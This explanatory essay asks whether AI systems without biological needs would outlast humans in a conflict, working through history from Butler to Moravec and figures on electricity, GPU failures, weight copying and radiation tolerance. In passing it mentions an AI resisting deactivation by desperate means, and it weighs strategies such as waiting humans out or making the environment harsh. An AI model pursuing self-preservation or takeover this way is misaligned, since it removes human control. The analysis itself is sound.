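# Would AI systems without biological needs outlast humans, and what would that mean for conflict?

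## What does it mean to say that machines would outlast humans?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not eat, breathe or sleep, so some people conclude that they would outlive humanity in any hard contest, such as a war or a long siege. Others reply that the machines depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, all staffed by humans. Writers have argued since at least 1863 over whether machines would succeed their makers. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "outlast" to mean several different things.

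The AI systems discussed here are software. They run on accelerators, the specialised chips that large AI models require, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies house these chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply electricity and cooling. To act on the physical world, the software needs either people who do what it asks or equipment that it controls. The usual word for that equipment is "robots", which covers both machines that walk on two legs and factory arms bolted to the floor. An operator can copy one model onto many machines, so the system can survive the loss of a single machine, but it cannot run unless some working hardware remains.

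Biological needs are what a human body needs to stay alive: food, water, oxygen, sleep, and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation. Operating needs are what an AI system needs to keep running: electricity, cooling, working hardware, repair and replacement parts. A survival advantage is a greater chance than a rival's of continuing to exist under the same conditions, so any claim about one has to specify the environment and the span of time. A solar-powered rover is far more likely than a person without a spacesuit to last an hour on a sunlit plain on the Moon, but a family of farmers is far more likely than a data centre to last ten years in a valley with a river, good soil and no electricity.

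In discussions of conflict, a misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would all find survival and resources useful. Without a thesis like this, there is little reason to expect a machine to act to keep itself running, since most machines do not.

### The argument in premises

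Laid out in steps, the case for the machines goes like this:

1. Humans die without food, water, air, rest and shelter.
2. Machines need none of these.
3. Therefore, in a harsh enough environment, the humans die and the machines remain.
4. Therefore, in a conflict, the machines can win by waiting, or by making the environment harsh.

Nobody disputes line 1. Line 2 is nearly true, although a data centre does need a roof, but it supports less than it seems to because machines that need no food still have other needs. Line 3 follows only if the harsh environment still meets those needs. Sometimes it does, as in a vacuum, which deprives a person of air but doesn't stop a solar panel from working. But a flood or a collapsed electricity grid harms both humans and machines, so the outcome depends on which fail first, and a list of human weaknesses isn't enough to determine that.

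Line 4 also requires that the two sides have something to fight about, that the humans fail to do anything effective while the machines wait, and that the machines keep going without the people they are waiting out, who currently run the power stations. Waiting and making the environment harsh are also separate strategies. An army besieging a castle can wait if its supplies outlast the castle's, but if it poisons the river, it needs a poison that will not reach its own camp. Evidence that machines could manage one strategy is therefore not evidence that they could manage the other.

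### Endurance, population survival and displacement

In the modest version of the claim, which concerns endurance, one machine keeps working longer than one human body stays alive. Engineers can test this by putting the machine in a vacuum chamber or a radiation beam, recording when it fails, and comparing that time with known human limits. The result holds for that machine in that environment.

Population survival is a much larger claim, that AI systems as a group would carry on after a catastrophe killed all or nearly all humans. Durable individuals do not establish it, because a population's survival also depends on replacement. The longest human life on record is 122 years, but the species has existed for about 300,000 years because people replace themselves. If, to use invented numbers, a tenth of the working accelerators failed each year and nobody made new ones, the share still working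 after *t* years would be 0.9 to the power *t*. That share would drop below a half in the seventh year and below one in a hundred in the forty-fourth. Halving the failure rate would roughly double those times, but the fleet would still die out. The relevant evidence is therefore about who or what mines the ore, makes the chips and fits the spare parts, and how much of that industrial work would continue without people.

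In displacement, AI systems or the firms that run them take over resources that people need to live, and the human population falls as a result. This requires no catastrophe and perhaps no violence. To support this claim, one would have to show that both sides want the same scarce resources, that the AI side can acquire them faster or pay more for them, and that no law or bargain stops the process. The claim depends little on how long chips last in a vacuum.

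The claims are independent. A space probe can keep transmitting after its builders have died without founding a population. AI systems able to survive without humans might still live alongside them indefinitely. And one population can displace another that has the same bodily needs.

### Butler's letter and its descendants

On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler asked what sort of creature would follow man in the supremacy of the earth, and answered that people were already building it. He was living in New Zealand at the time. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machine evolution, recounts that he had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived there.

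Butler's machines evolve much as animals do, with usefulness to man in the place of natural selection. The pocket watch descends from the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks extinct. There is an endurance claim in the letter as well: machines die, Butler allows, but they pass at once into a new phase of existence, since no machine dies in every part at the same instant. (A modern reader would call this salvage.)

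Butler then raises the standard objection to the idea that machines would outlast humans. People feed machines, repair them and bring their young into the world, so "were mankind to cease, the machines would be as badly off or even worse". He compares this to the fearful loss of human life that would follow if every animal in Great Britain except man died and all trade with other countries stopped. He thought machines would depend on people until they developed reproductive organs of their own, which he considered a remote prospect even though machinery already helped to make machinery. The researcher Ajeya Cotra calls what lies beyond that point self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems, machines and industry that could together maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died.

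Butler draws two conflicting conclusions from this dependence. At first he expects the machines to treat people kindly, because they will need people as people need cattle. A page later he calls for war to the death against every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. The letter is at least half a joke, but both conclusions have serious counterparts in the theory of conflict. Mutual need gives each side a reason to keep the peace. If one side may one day stop needing the other, though, the other has a reason to strike early.

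According to Butler, the letter was the first part he wrote of *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872. The novel's chapters on machines describe a country that destroyed most of its machinery after a scholar argued that machines would replace humans. The scholar says that machines already reproduce, because they use people to make more machines. Red clover also needs the bumblebee to reproduce, and nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. This is a fair reply to anyone who denies that machines can multiply, but it does not answer Butler's own earlier remark, since clover would not long survive the loss of the bees.

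The mathematician Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* in a talk for a BBC radio programme, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, that there would be "no question of the machines dying", and that they could sharpen their wits on one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. His argument rests mainly on their intelligence, with some support from their not dying, and leaves out the feeding and mending that troubled Butler.

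### Moravec's mammals and Joy's alarm

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the endurance claim in his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, where he called sunlit vacuum "as benign for mechanics, electronics and optics as it is lethal" to the wet chemistry of living things. On Earth, he expected fully automated companies to move to sites too hot, too dry or too poisonous for people, because the land would be cheaper. Humans in the essay keep the vote, tax the robot companies and live on the proceeds, like citizens of a rich oil state. The machines don't starve them out, and the companies need human customers to earn the money for the tax. The ruthless competition happens in space, among former companies and former humans beyond the reach of Earth's law, where neighbours are likely to eat any entity that falls behind.

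Moravec's best-known argument comes from a later book, *Robot*, and reached many readers when Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in Wired magazine in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Moravec wrote that South America once had pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers, and that placental mammals from the north displaced nearly all of them within a few thousand years of the isthmus of Panama rising. He argued that superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would bid against each other for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond human means, and people who could not buy the necessities of life would be "squeezed out of existence". He added that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax robot labour to keep humans in high style, perhaps for a long while.

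Placental mammals had the same biological needs as marsupials, and Moravec says they won because they were slightly better at the same way of life. The comparison therefore supports displacement but has no bearing on freedom from biological needs. The natural history is also more complicated than he suggests, since southern animals such as opossums and armadillos moved north across the same land bridge and still live there. The economic mechanism could still hold without the comparison, but it would need support from evidence about prices, property and taxes.

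In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec grants that the machines could rather quickly "displace us from existence". He does not think this prospect terrible, because he regards the machines as humanity's children, to whom people should give every advantage before bowing out. The reviewer James Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, found little in the record of artificial intelligence to support Moravec's thesis but thought his defence of it worth pondering.

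Joy was alarmed. He set Moravec beside a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, in which people come to rely on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. This reverses the dependence Butler described. Joy's own contribution was to stress self-replication, since a bomb goes off only once but one robot can become many. If he was right, machines would acquire the reproductive organs that Butler thought they lacked. But Joy mostly asserts this about future robots, and he concedes that replication inside computer networks does limited harm, at worst taking down a machine or a network. Software is easy to copy, but it runs on accelerators that take an industry to make.

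Newer writing on machine advantages emphasizes how many AI instances could run. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective computing power. After ten years at that rate, ten billion instances could run for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. They stress that each factor is uncertain, and they do not forecast robotics. A workforce of that size would matter a great deal for displacement. For population survival, however, the investment factor shows a dependence on humans, since it consists of people paying for hardware that other people build and install.

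Optimists about AI also cite the frailty of human bodies. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opposing opinions on AI risk, lists it on their side, along with the idea that AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule. People find the premise about bodies frightening or consoling depending on what they assume about the machines' goals.

### The case for having a living body

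A few writers hold that biology gives humans the advantage. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, published in AI & Society, William Stewart (2024) attributes this advantage to the central nervous system. He argues that it lets people feel pain, fear and love, and so understand from their own experience what their actions do to others. In his view, lasting ethical systems require this understanding, and only a being with such ethics is fit to lead. An AI system could imitate empathy, as a psychopath does, but he argues that it could stop within one processing cycle. Stewart also concludes that engineers could not build a nervous system because it has to be grown. He quotes an estimate that a single synapse contains about 1,000 distinct proteins, whose possible interactions would take some 2,000 years to analyse fully.

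That last step assumes that feeling depends on the whole molecular detail of a body. Many philosophers of mind would disagree and say that it depends on how the parts function together, which a coarser copy might preserve. Even if Stewart is right throughout, his conclusion is about who ought to lead and leaves open who would survive. He grants that AI systems may surpass people on almost every measure, and that one facing deactivation might go to desperate lengths to prevent it without feeling anything. An opponent with those abilities and no dependable ethics is more dangerous, so his paper gives more reason to worry about conflict.

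Stewart observes that nobody can assemble a human from parts, and that one has to grow from an embryo over nine months. He means this as proof that engineers cannot copy people, but it also suggests an argument about survival. A human body builds itself, and repairs much of its own damage, using food and water that a small farm can provide, and no AI accelerator does anything similar.

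## What do machines need in place of food, air and rest?

AI systems have rough counterparts to nearly every biological need. However, they depend on separate equipment, and on people to install and repair it, for services that a body mostly provides for itself.

| Human need | Machine counterpart | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Food: about 97 watts, averaged over a day | Electricity: about 1,000 watts for one large accelerator, before cooling | A person can live for weeks on body fat. A chip without a battery stops at once |
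| Oxygen | None, though moving air often carries heat away | A person dies within minutes without it |
| Sweating | Fans, pumps, radiators, cooling towers | Sweat glands grow with the body. Cooling plant is more machinery to maintain |
| Sleep: about eight hours a day | Faults and restarts for chips, charging for robots | Sleep comes daily. Faults come at random |
| Healing | Error correction, then spare parts | A cut closes by itself. A dead chip stays dead |
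| Reproduction | Copying software, manufacturing hardware | Software copies in minutes or hours. Hardware takes a chain of factories |

Machines also tolerate interruptions in supply far better than bodies do. Ten minutes without oxygen usually kills a person. A server that loses power for a month can normally start again from its disks, if the building stayed dry and someone or something switches it on.

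### Food and electricity

A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, the reference figure on American food labels, takes in energy at an average rate of 97 watts. Nvidia rates its B200 accelerator at up to 1,000 watts, so one chip at full power uses about as much energy as ten people.

The comparison of land goes the other way. British farmers harvest about 8 tonnes of wheat per hectare (10,000 square metres), and a kilogram of wheat holds about 3,400 kilocalories on standard food-composition figures:

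8,000 kg × 3,400 kcal ÷ (2,000 kcal × 365 days) ≈ 37 people per hectare, or about 270 square metres each.

In a fairly sunny place such as southern Spain, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day, night and the seasons. Ordinary commercial solar panels convert about 20% of it:

1,000 W ÷ (200 W/m² × 0.20) = 25 square metres per accelerator.

The chip uses ten times as much power as a person fed on wheat but needs about a tenth of the land, because each square metre of wheat supplies about 0.36 watts of food at these yields, while a square metre of solar panel supplies 40 watts of electricity. The two calculations assume different climates. In Britain, where sunlight averages nearer 110 watts per square metre, the panels would cover about 45 square metres.

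Twenty-five square metres is also too low for a working system. Nvidia rates a server with eight B200s at about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator including its share of the ordinary processors, memory and fans. If cooling adds a fifth, and half the solar farm's ground is left empty so that the rows don't shade each other, each accelerator needs about 107 square metres in the sunny location. That figure excludes battery losses and the extra panels needed for a dark winter.

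The figure for food is also optimistic. Nobody stays healthy on wheat alone, and a yield of 8 tonnes a hectare depends on fertiliser, diesel and carefully bred seed. With hand tools and no synthetic fertiliser, one tonne a hectare is a plausible yield, and each person would need more than 2,000 square metres. Farming that much land by hand takes a lot of labour, but people fed themselves in roughly this way for thousands of years.

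It is hard to tell from these figures whether machines or humans are more efficient, because nobody knows how many chips equal one worker. By the calculations above, powering about two and a half accelerators takes as much land as feeding one person, but the number needed to match a worker depends on the job and the model. One group of chips can serve many users at once, which favours the machines, but physical work also requires a robot, which uses energy too. The calculations also leave out manufacturing. Farmers can sow next year's wheat with grain from this year's, whereas panels and chips wear out and their replacements have to be made in factories.

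### Sweat and cooling

Nearly all the energy that a body or a chip takes in leaves it as heat. Evaporating a litre of water carries off about 2.4 million joules, so a person could shed a day's heat with about 3.5 litres of sweat. A 1,000-watt accelerator would need about 36 litres a day. Many data centres evaporate water in cooling towers. Others circulate a liquid in a closed loop and blow air over radiators, which uses less water but more electricity.

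Weather affects machines only slightly while their cooling equipment works. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training speed varied by 1 to 2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat. Supplying power was harder, because consumption could change by tens of megawatts in an instant when thousands of GPUs paused or resumed together, which strained the electricity grid.

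### Downtime

For a chip, the nearest thing to sleep is the time it spends broken or restarting. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), Cui, Ranjan and colleagues tracked the 1,168 GPUs in Delta, a computer at the University of Illinois, for 855 days. The average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time, which means about 7 minutes of downtime a day, compared with 480 minutes for a person who sleeps eight hours. Some faults lasted much longer. One took 23 hours to clear, and a memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring was in place to trigger a reset.

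Large training runs are harder to keep going because they usually need every chip to work at once. One failed GPU can force thousands of others to stop and go back to the last saved copy of the work. Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, point out that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day.

Over 54 days, Meta's training of Llama 3 stopped 466 times, and 419 of those stops were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta traced roughly 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and only three stops needed significant work from staff because software handled the rest. Software can move a job off a faulty server, but someone still has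 to repair the server.

Meta later reported fewer interruptions per server. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate works out to 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Cooling accounted for 2 of the 678 interruptions on the later job.

Larger jobs fail more often, which cancels the improvement. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart fully, so only 44% of the time would go on training. They divide the GPUs into groups so that the healthy groups can continue while one recovers, which raises that share to 80%. Simple scaling from the smaller job's failure rate gives about 50 minutes between failures, and other researchers have estimated about 30, so all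 of these numbers are uncertain.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes how a smaller cluster, with 504 B200 GPUs in 63 servers, recovered from failures. It had 17 failures in 55 days. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when software retried the job automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted it by hand. Automatic retries succeeded in only four of twelve cases, a small sample, compared with one in eight for manual recovery. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job.

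These figures are for training, which is the worst case. A finished model can answer questions on one server or a few, so a fault there stops only one copy. Survival depends on how many chips fail permanently, and that number is much harder to find.

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* extrapolated from Meta's Llama 3 training run to a GPU failure rate of about 9% a year. This estimate treats every GPU-related interruption as a dead chip, though most probably were not. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, distinguishes failures that a restart fixes from those that require a hardware reset, repair or replacement. It cites a study of 256 GPUs in which a restart fixed 73% of failures. If that share held at Meta, the 9% would fall to about 2.5%, and some of those chips would need only a reset.

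*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures required repair by the vendor. But according to the blogger Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. The two accounts differ partly because IBM's figure includes failures of parts that a technician can swap, and swapping them can keep a server in use for years.

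### How robots rest

Robots come closer to needing rest in the ordinary sense, because a walking machine has to carry its energy. Boston Dynamics (2026) says its humanoid robot Atlas runs for four hours on a battery, or two with heavy lifting. Atlas walks to a station and changes its own battery in 3 minutes, and an empty battery recharges in 90 minutes. With a charged spare always waiting, the robot could in principle lift things for 120 minutes out of every 123, or nearly 98% of the day.

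Other makers quote similar numbers. The Walker S2, from the Chinese company UBTech, runs for two hours walking or four standing and swaps its own battery in about 3 minutes, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robot swaps its own battery to work 24/7*. Futurism's *Wild Video Shows Robot Changing Its Own Battery* puts a recharge at 90 minutes. Agility Robotics has chosen fast charging for Digit 5. Fakti's *The Digit 5 humanoid robot can work for more than 20 hours* reports 90 minutes of work for every 9 on the charger, five times the ratio of the previous model. The first customers get the robot in 2027, so the twenty-hour day is a company forecast that nobody has yet seen in a warehouse.

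OODA Loop's *Figure unveils fireproof humanoid robot battery with 94% more energy capacity* reports that Figure, a Californian company, claims its Figure 03 humanoid robot can run for up to five hours at peak performance on a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery. That implies a draw of about 460 watts, nearly five times the 97 watts a person averages over a day, although a person doing heavy labour also uses well above that average.

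Time between repairs would matter more for endurance than battery life, but makers disclose very little about it. The Atlas specification sheet advertises parts that customers can replace on site and a certificate for those who do their own repairs, but gives no service interval. iXBT Live's *Agility Robotics оснащает своего робота новыми аккумуляторами* notes that neither Agility nor its battery supplier has published how many charges Digit 5's battery will last, and that the robot's six-figure price includes a maintenance contract. UBTech's swap stations check the health of each battery, and a technician replaces the worn ones.

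Batteries alone would limit how long a robot could run without replacement parts. Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot, lifting around the clock, would drain a full battery nearly twelve times a day. If it alternated between two batteries that each lasted 1,000 charges (an illustrative figure, not the company's), both would wear out in under six months. Joints and hands also wear. Boston Dynamics specifies an operating range of −20 to 40°C for Atlas, roughly the range in which a suitably dressed person can work.

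### Healing and repair

Modern GPUs can recover from some memory faults on their own. Their memory corrects single-bit errors automatically, and when a row of memory cells goes bad, the chip can redirect its data to a spare row. The manufacturer builds in a fixed number of spare rows, and the data centre can't add more. Cui and colleagues report that when the spares run out, the redirection fails and the GPU may need a reset, and that staff replace GPUs that have the problem repeatedly.

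Memory errors are a growing problem in some GPU fleets. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, possibly because they carry more memory. Better containment partly offsets this, since an error may now crash one program and leave the chip usable.

The worst faults produce wrong answers without triggering an alarm. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, which Salpekar and colleagues traced to seven servers. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Investigators found the server responsible by using diagnostic tools and working out which machine held that part of the model.

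People still do most physical repairs, but companies are trying to automate them. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that two-armed robots at Meta's Iowa site have practised cable work under human supervision for about a year. At the Ohio campus, an arm on a scissor lift reseats components, and a finger-like device presses the power button on small computers. One worker fears that robots could replace 80% of the technicians, while many complain that the robots spend too long charging. The robots are still slower than people, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*.

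A crowded server rack is a difficult place to work. Microsoft has demonstrated a pair of robotic arms for replacing transceivers, the small plugs that connect optical cables. One arm holds the tangle of cables aside while the other inserts the part. Nvidia and its manufacturer Foxconn face much the same problem in assembly. ServerNews' *Машины, которые делают машины* describes their robots for building test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its servers before delivery. The robots fit a power bar with a success rate above 95%, against a target of 99.5%, and plug in connectors successfully 90 to 95% of the time. If each tray has four cables and the errors are independent, the robots would get all four right between 66% and 81% of the time. They also take about 40 seconds per cable, while the target is 72 seconds for all four, and Nvidia does not consider the technique ready for mass use.

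So robots can already do some of the job, and the failure rates above should fall. But repair robots still need parts from elsewhere, even in facilities designed to run without people. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for a one-megawatt data centre in space, where robots do the maintenance and other robots recover those that break. The design includes a first-line stock of 2 to 2.5 kilograms of spare units per kilowatt, or up to 2.5 tonnes in all, with resupply planned every six months.

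### Copying and Hinton's claim of immortality

Much of this does not apply to software. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) argues that digital computers can run exactly the same model on physically different hardware, "which makes the model immortal". He means the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. If a machine burns out, its operator can load a saved copy of the weights onto a new one and run the same model. A brain cannot be copied this way, because the strengths of its connections are useful only to the particular neurons they connect.

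Hinton contrasts this with computers that would work more like brains, using analog hardware at very low power. Each device would exploit the quirks of its own hardware, so whatever it learned would be lost when it failed. He calls this "mortal computation", according to *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence* (2024), a blog summary of his talk. The immortal kind, according to the abstract, requires high energy use and precise fabrication. In practice, that means a power supply and a chip industry.

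The claim is right about a model's weights, which don't age and can be copied without loss. Humans can pass on knowledge and genes, but nobody can restore a dead person from a backup. This difference would give AI systems a serious advantage in a conflict, since an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the weights.

The file still has to be stored on hardware, however, and storage decays. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a study of 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months, in which more than 400,000 checks found data that no longer matched its checksum, a short number computed from the data to reveal changes. The disk controllers had missed 30,000 of these mismatches, and the system found them only by reading everything back. The paper also cites a six-month test at CERN, the European physics laboratory, which found a little over one byte in a billion permanently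 wrong. At that rate, about 1,000 bytes would be wrong in the largest Llama 3 model, whose 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Most such changes would probably do no harm, but a few in the wrong place might.

Keeping several copies of data, comparing them regularly and overwriting the bad ones is an inexpensive way to protect against decay. This maintenance stops if the machines that do the comparing stop. Microsoft's Project Silica aims to store data in glass for thousands of years, which would largely solve the problem of decay, but a person or robot would still need a working device to read the glass.

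The other condition is hardware that can run the file. Llama 3's 810 gigabytes would need the memory of at least five B200 chips, which have 192 gigabytes each. Compatibility takes work even between neighbouring generations of chip. Lablup describes engineers struggling with software that did not yet support their newly installed B200 cluster. Compatibility is probably the lesser obstacle, because weights are numbers and the arithmetic is well known, so a patient programmer could run them slowly on almost any computer with enough storage. Without a working computer, the stored model cannot run at all.

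Copying a model to several sites protects it very well against losses that strike one place at a time. If each of five sites had an independent one-in-ten chance of destruction, the chance of losing all five would be one in 100,000. But the sites are not independent if they all get chips from the same few factories. Losing those factories could disrupt every site, and a sixth copy of the weights would not replace the missing chips.

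## In which harsh environments do machines outlast people, and where do they fail first?

Engineers have already put machines in most of the places that kill people, and how long those machines have worked is a direct test of whether AI systems would outlast humans. Machines outlast people by a wide margin in vacuum, on Mars and in intense radiation. But the longest-lived machines did very little computing, and people on the ground kept most of them running.

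### Spacecraft and astronauts

In a vacuum, a person loses consciousness in about 15 seconds and dies within a few minutes. A spacesuit can keep them alive for about eight hours. NASA's two Voyager probes have been working in space since 1977.

Each Voyager probe turns the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity. The supply started at about 470 watts and falls by about 4 watts a year, so engineers keep switching equipment off. Shutdowns in February and March 2025 left each probe running three of its ten original science instruments (NASA JPL, *NASA Turns Off 2 Voyager Science Instruments to Extend Mission*, 2025). Engineers switched off another one on Voyager 1 on 17 April 2026 (NASA JPL, *NASA Shuts Off Instrument on Voyager 1 to Keep Spacecraft Operating*, 2026). NASA expects that rearranging Voyager 2's power supply will keep its last three instruments running for at least an extra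 year.

The engineers also repair the probes by radio. In late 2024 Voyager 1 unexpectedly switched from its main transmitter to a much weaker one, and NASA reports that the team restored the main one from 24.9 billion kilometres away, where a command takes 23 hours to arrive. The Voyagers have therefore lasted 49 years with the help of a ground crew, and nobody knows how long they would have lasted alone.

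The Mars rover Opportunity landed in January 2004 for a mission of 90 Martian days and worked for more than 14 years. An astronaut needs about 0.8 kilograms of oxygen, 2.5 of drinking water and 1.8 of packaged food a day. Over Opportunity's working life, that would have come to about 27 tonnes, while the rover itself weighed 185 kilograms. Recycling would reduce this a lot (the International Space Station recovers about 98% of its water), but the food alone would still have weighed more than 9 tonnes.

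Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees argue in *The End of Astronauts* (2022) that exploration should be left to robots, which need no life support or return trip, cost far less to send and improve with each generation. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford made the case for human explorers in *Dispelling the Myth of Robotic Efficiency* (2012). The two moonwalkers of Apollo 17 drove about 36 kilometres in three days in 1972, while the Mars rover Opportunity took about eight years to go nearly as far. The astronauts also brought home 110 kilograms of rock and soil.

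Crawford is right about output per day, although the gap should narrow now that rovers plan much of their own driving. But his point has little bearing on survival. The Apollo 17 crew had to leave after three days because they could not carry supplies for a much longer stay.

A bigger problem with generalising from spacecraft to AI systems is that spacecraft compute very little. A Voyager has about 70 kilobytes of memory, and the weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up more than ten million times as much. The plutonium generator on each of the newer rovers, Curiosity and Perseverance, supplied about 110 watts when new, so powering one B200 accelerator would take about nine of these generators.

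### Radiation doses for bodies and chips

A gray is one joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of material. A sievert is the same quantity weighted for biological harm. The two are numerically equal for gamma rays, the main hazard near melted nuclear fuel. A dose of about 4 gray received over a short time kills half of untreated people.

Commercial chips typically fail after absorbing between 20 and several hundred gray of radiation, because charge builds up in their insulating layers until the transistors no longer switch properly. Radiation-hardened chips survive 1,000 to 10,000 gray, but they are expensive and several generations behind commercial ones. The Curiosity rover's hardened main processor runs at up to 200 megahertz, slower than the processor in a cheap phone.

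AI accelerators belong to the commercial group, and until recently nobody had published radiation tests of a data-centre model. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) fired a proton beam at Google's Trillium chip, a tensor processing unit (TPU), while it ran memory tests and a language-model workload. The chip's high-bandwidth memory began to behave irregularly at 20 gray. Everything else worked up to 150 gray, the highest dose tested, though only one chip received that much.

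| Dose | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0.17 gray | On average, one undetected wrong result from the TPU. A person feels nothing |
| 1 gray | Radiation sickness |
| 4 gray | Death of half of untreated people |
| 20 gray | First irregularities in the TPU's memory |
| 150 gray | No permanent failure in the TPU |
| 1,000 to 10,000 gray | Failure of hardened chips |

The first row is unfavorable to the machines. When a proton hits a chip, it can leave a trail of charge that flips a stored bit from 0 to 1 or disturbs a calculation. Error-correcting memory catches many of these flips, but the TPU's logic circuits and small on-chip memory were more vulnerable, and errors there usually produced a wrong answer with no warning.

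In Google's proposed orbit, a TPU behind 10 millimetres of aluminium would absorb about 1.5 gray a year. It would make about nine silent errors a year, or one in roughly three million answers if it gave one answer a second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google think this is probably acceptable for running a finished model, but they say the effect on training needs more study. If 10,000 TPUs trained one model together, one of them would make a silent error about every six minutes.

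Other tests are at an early stage. NASA (2024) put a lower-power commercial accelerator, EdgeCortix's SAKURA-I, in a proton beam to count upsets and data errors, mainly to develop a method for comparing chips fairly. *Space AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small GPU computer, kept working under moderate radiation but with degraded performance.

The machines' advantage also shrinks when the radiation arrives slowly. Living cells repair much of the damage to their DNA within hours, so doctors split radiotherapy into daily doses of about 2 gray to let healthy tissue recover. Chips recover only slightly. Five years in Google's orbit would add up to 7.5 gray, nearly twice the dose that would kill half the people who received it at once. Someone who received it over five years would probably not die of radiation sickness, but would face a much higher risk of cancer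 and would pass NASA's career limit of 0.6 sieverts in under five months.

### The robots at Fukushima

Three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant melted down after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. In January 2017 the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), inserted a camera on a long pole into unit 2's containment vessel and estimated a dose rate of 530 sieverts an hour. A person there would receive 4 sieverts in 27 seconds. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Measure Highest Radiation Levels Yet Inside Fukushima’s Damaged Reactors* gives the estimate a 30% margin of error and notes that nobody had measured that spot before, so the estimate did not show that radiation was rising.

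On 9 February 2017, Tepco sent in a robot to clear a path at Fukushima. Dalton (2017), in *Robot Measures Highest Radiation Levels Yet In Fukushima PCV*, reports that radiation reached a new maximum of 650 sieverts an hour, and that the robot was designed to withstand 100 sieverts an hour for ten hours, or 1,000 sieverts in total. Two of its cameras failed after about two hours, and Tepco pulled it out before it finished the job. It had withstood roughly 250 times the dose that kills half of untreated people.

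A week later Tepco sent in the robot the path had been meant for, a scorpion-shaped machine with a camera and a dosimeter. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the robot measured 210 sieverts an hour and that Tepco blamed the mission's failure on a technical flaw. The robot never reached the area under the reactor vessel, according to World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel* (2017), but Tepco considered its readings useful for planning the clean-up.

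Later machines did better in less extreme parts of the plant. Boston Dynamics says crews have used its four-legged robot, Spot, since 2022 to film, measure radiation doses and collect debris in rooms that nobody had entered since the accident. In November 2024 a telescopic device brought out the first sample of melted fuel, which weighed 0.7 grams. About 880 tonnes of fuel and debris remain. At every stage people chose the route, operated the controls from a safer place and prepared the next robot.

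At Chernobyl in 1986, radiation and rubble disabled several of the remote-controlled machines clearing radioactive graphite from the roof, so Soviet commanders sent up more than 3,000 soldiers with shovels, many for only a minute or two each. No individual could have stayed as long as the machines did, but a large group could still do the job because each man took only a small part of the total dose.

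### Heat, cold and dust

A resting person without water survives about two days in desert heat that reaches 49°C. With plenty of water and shade, people live in such places permanently, unless the air is also so humid that sweat stops evaporating. Electronics work across a wider range of air temperatures, up to about 70°C for ordinary chips and 125°C for military ones.

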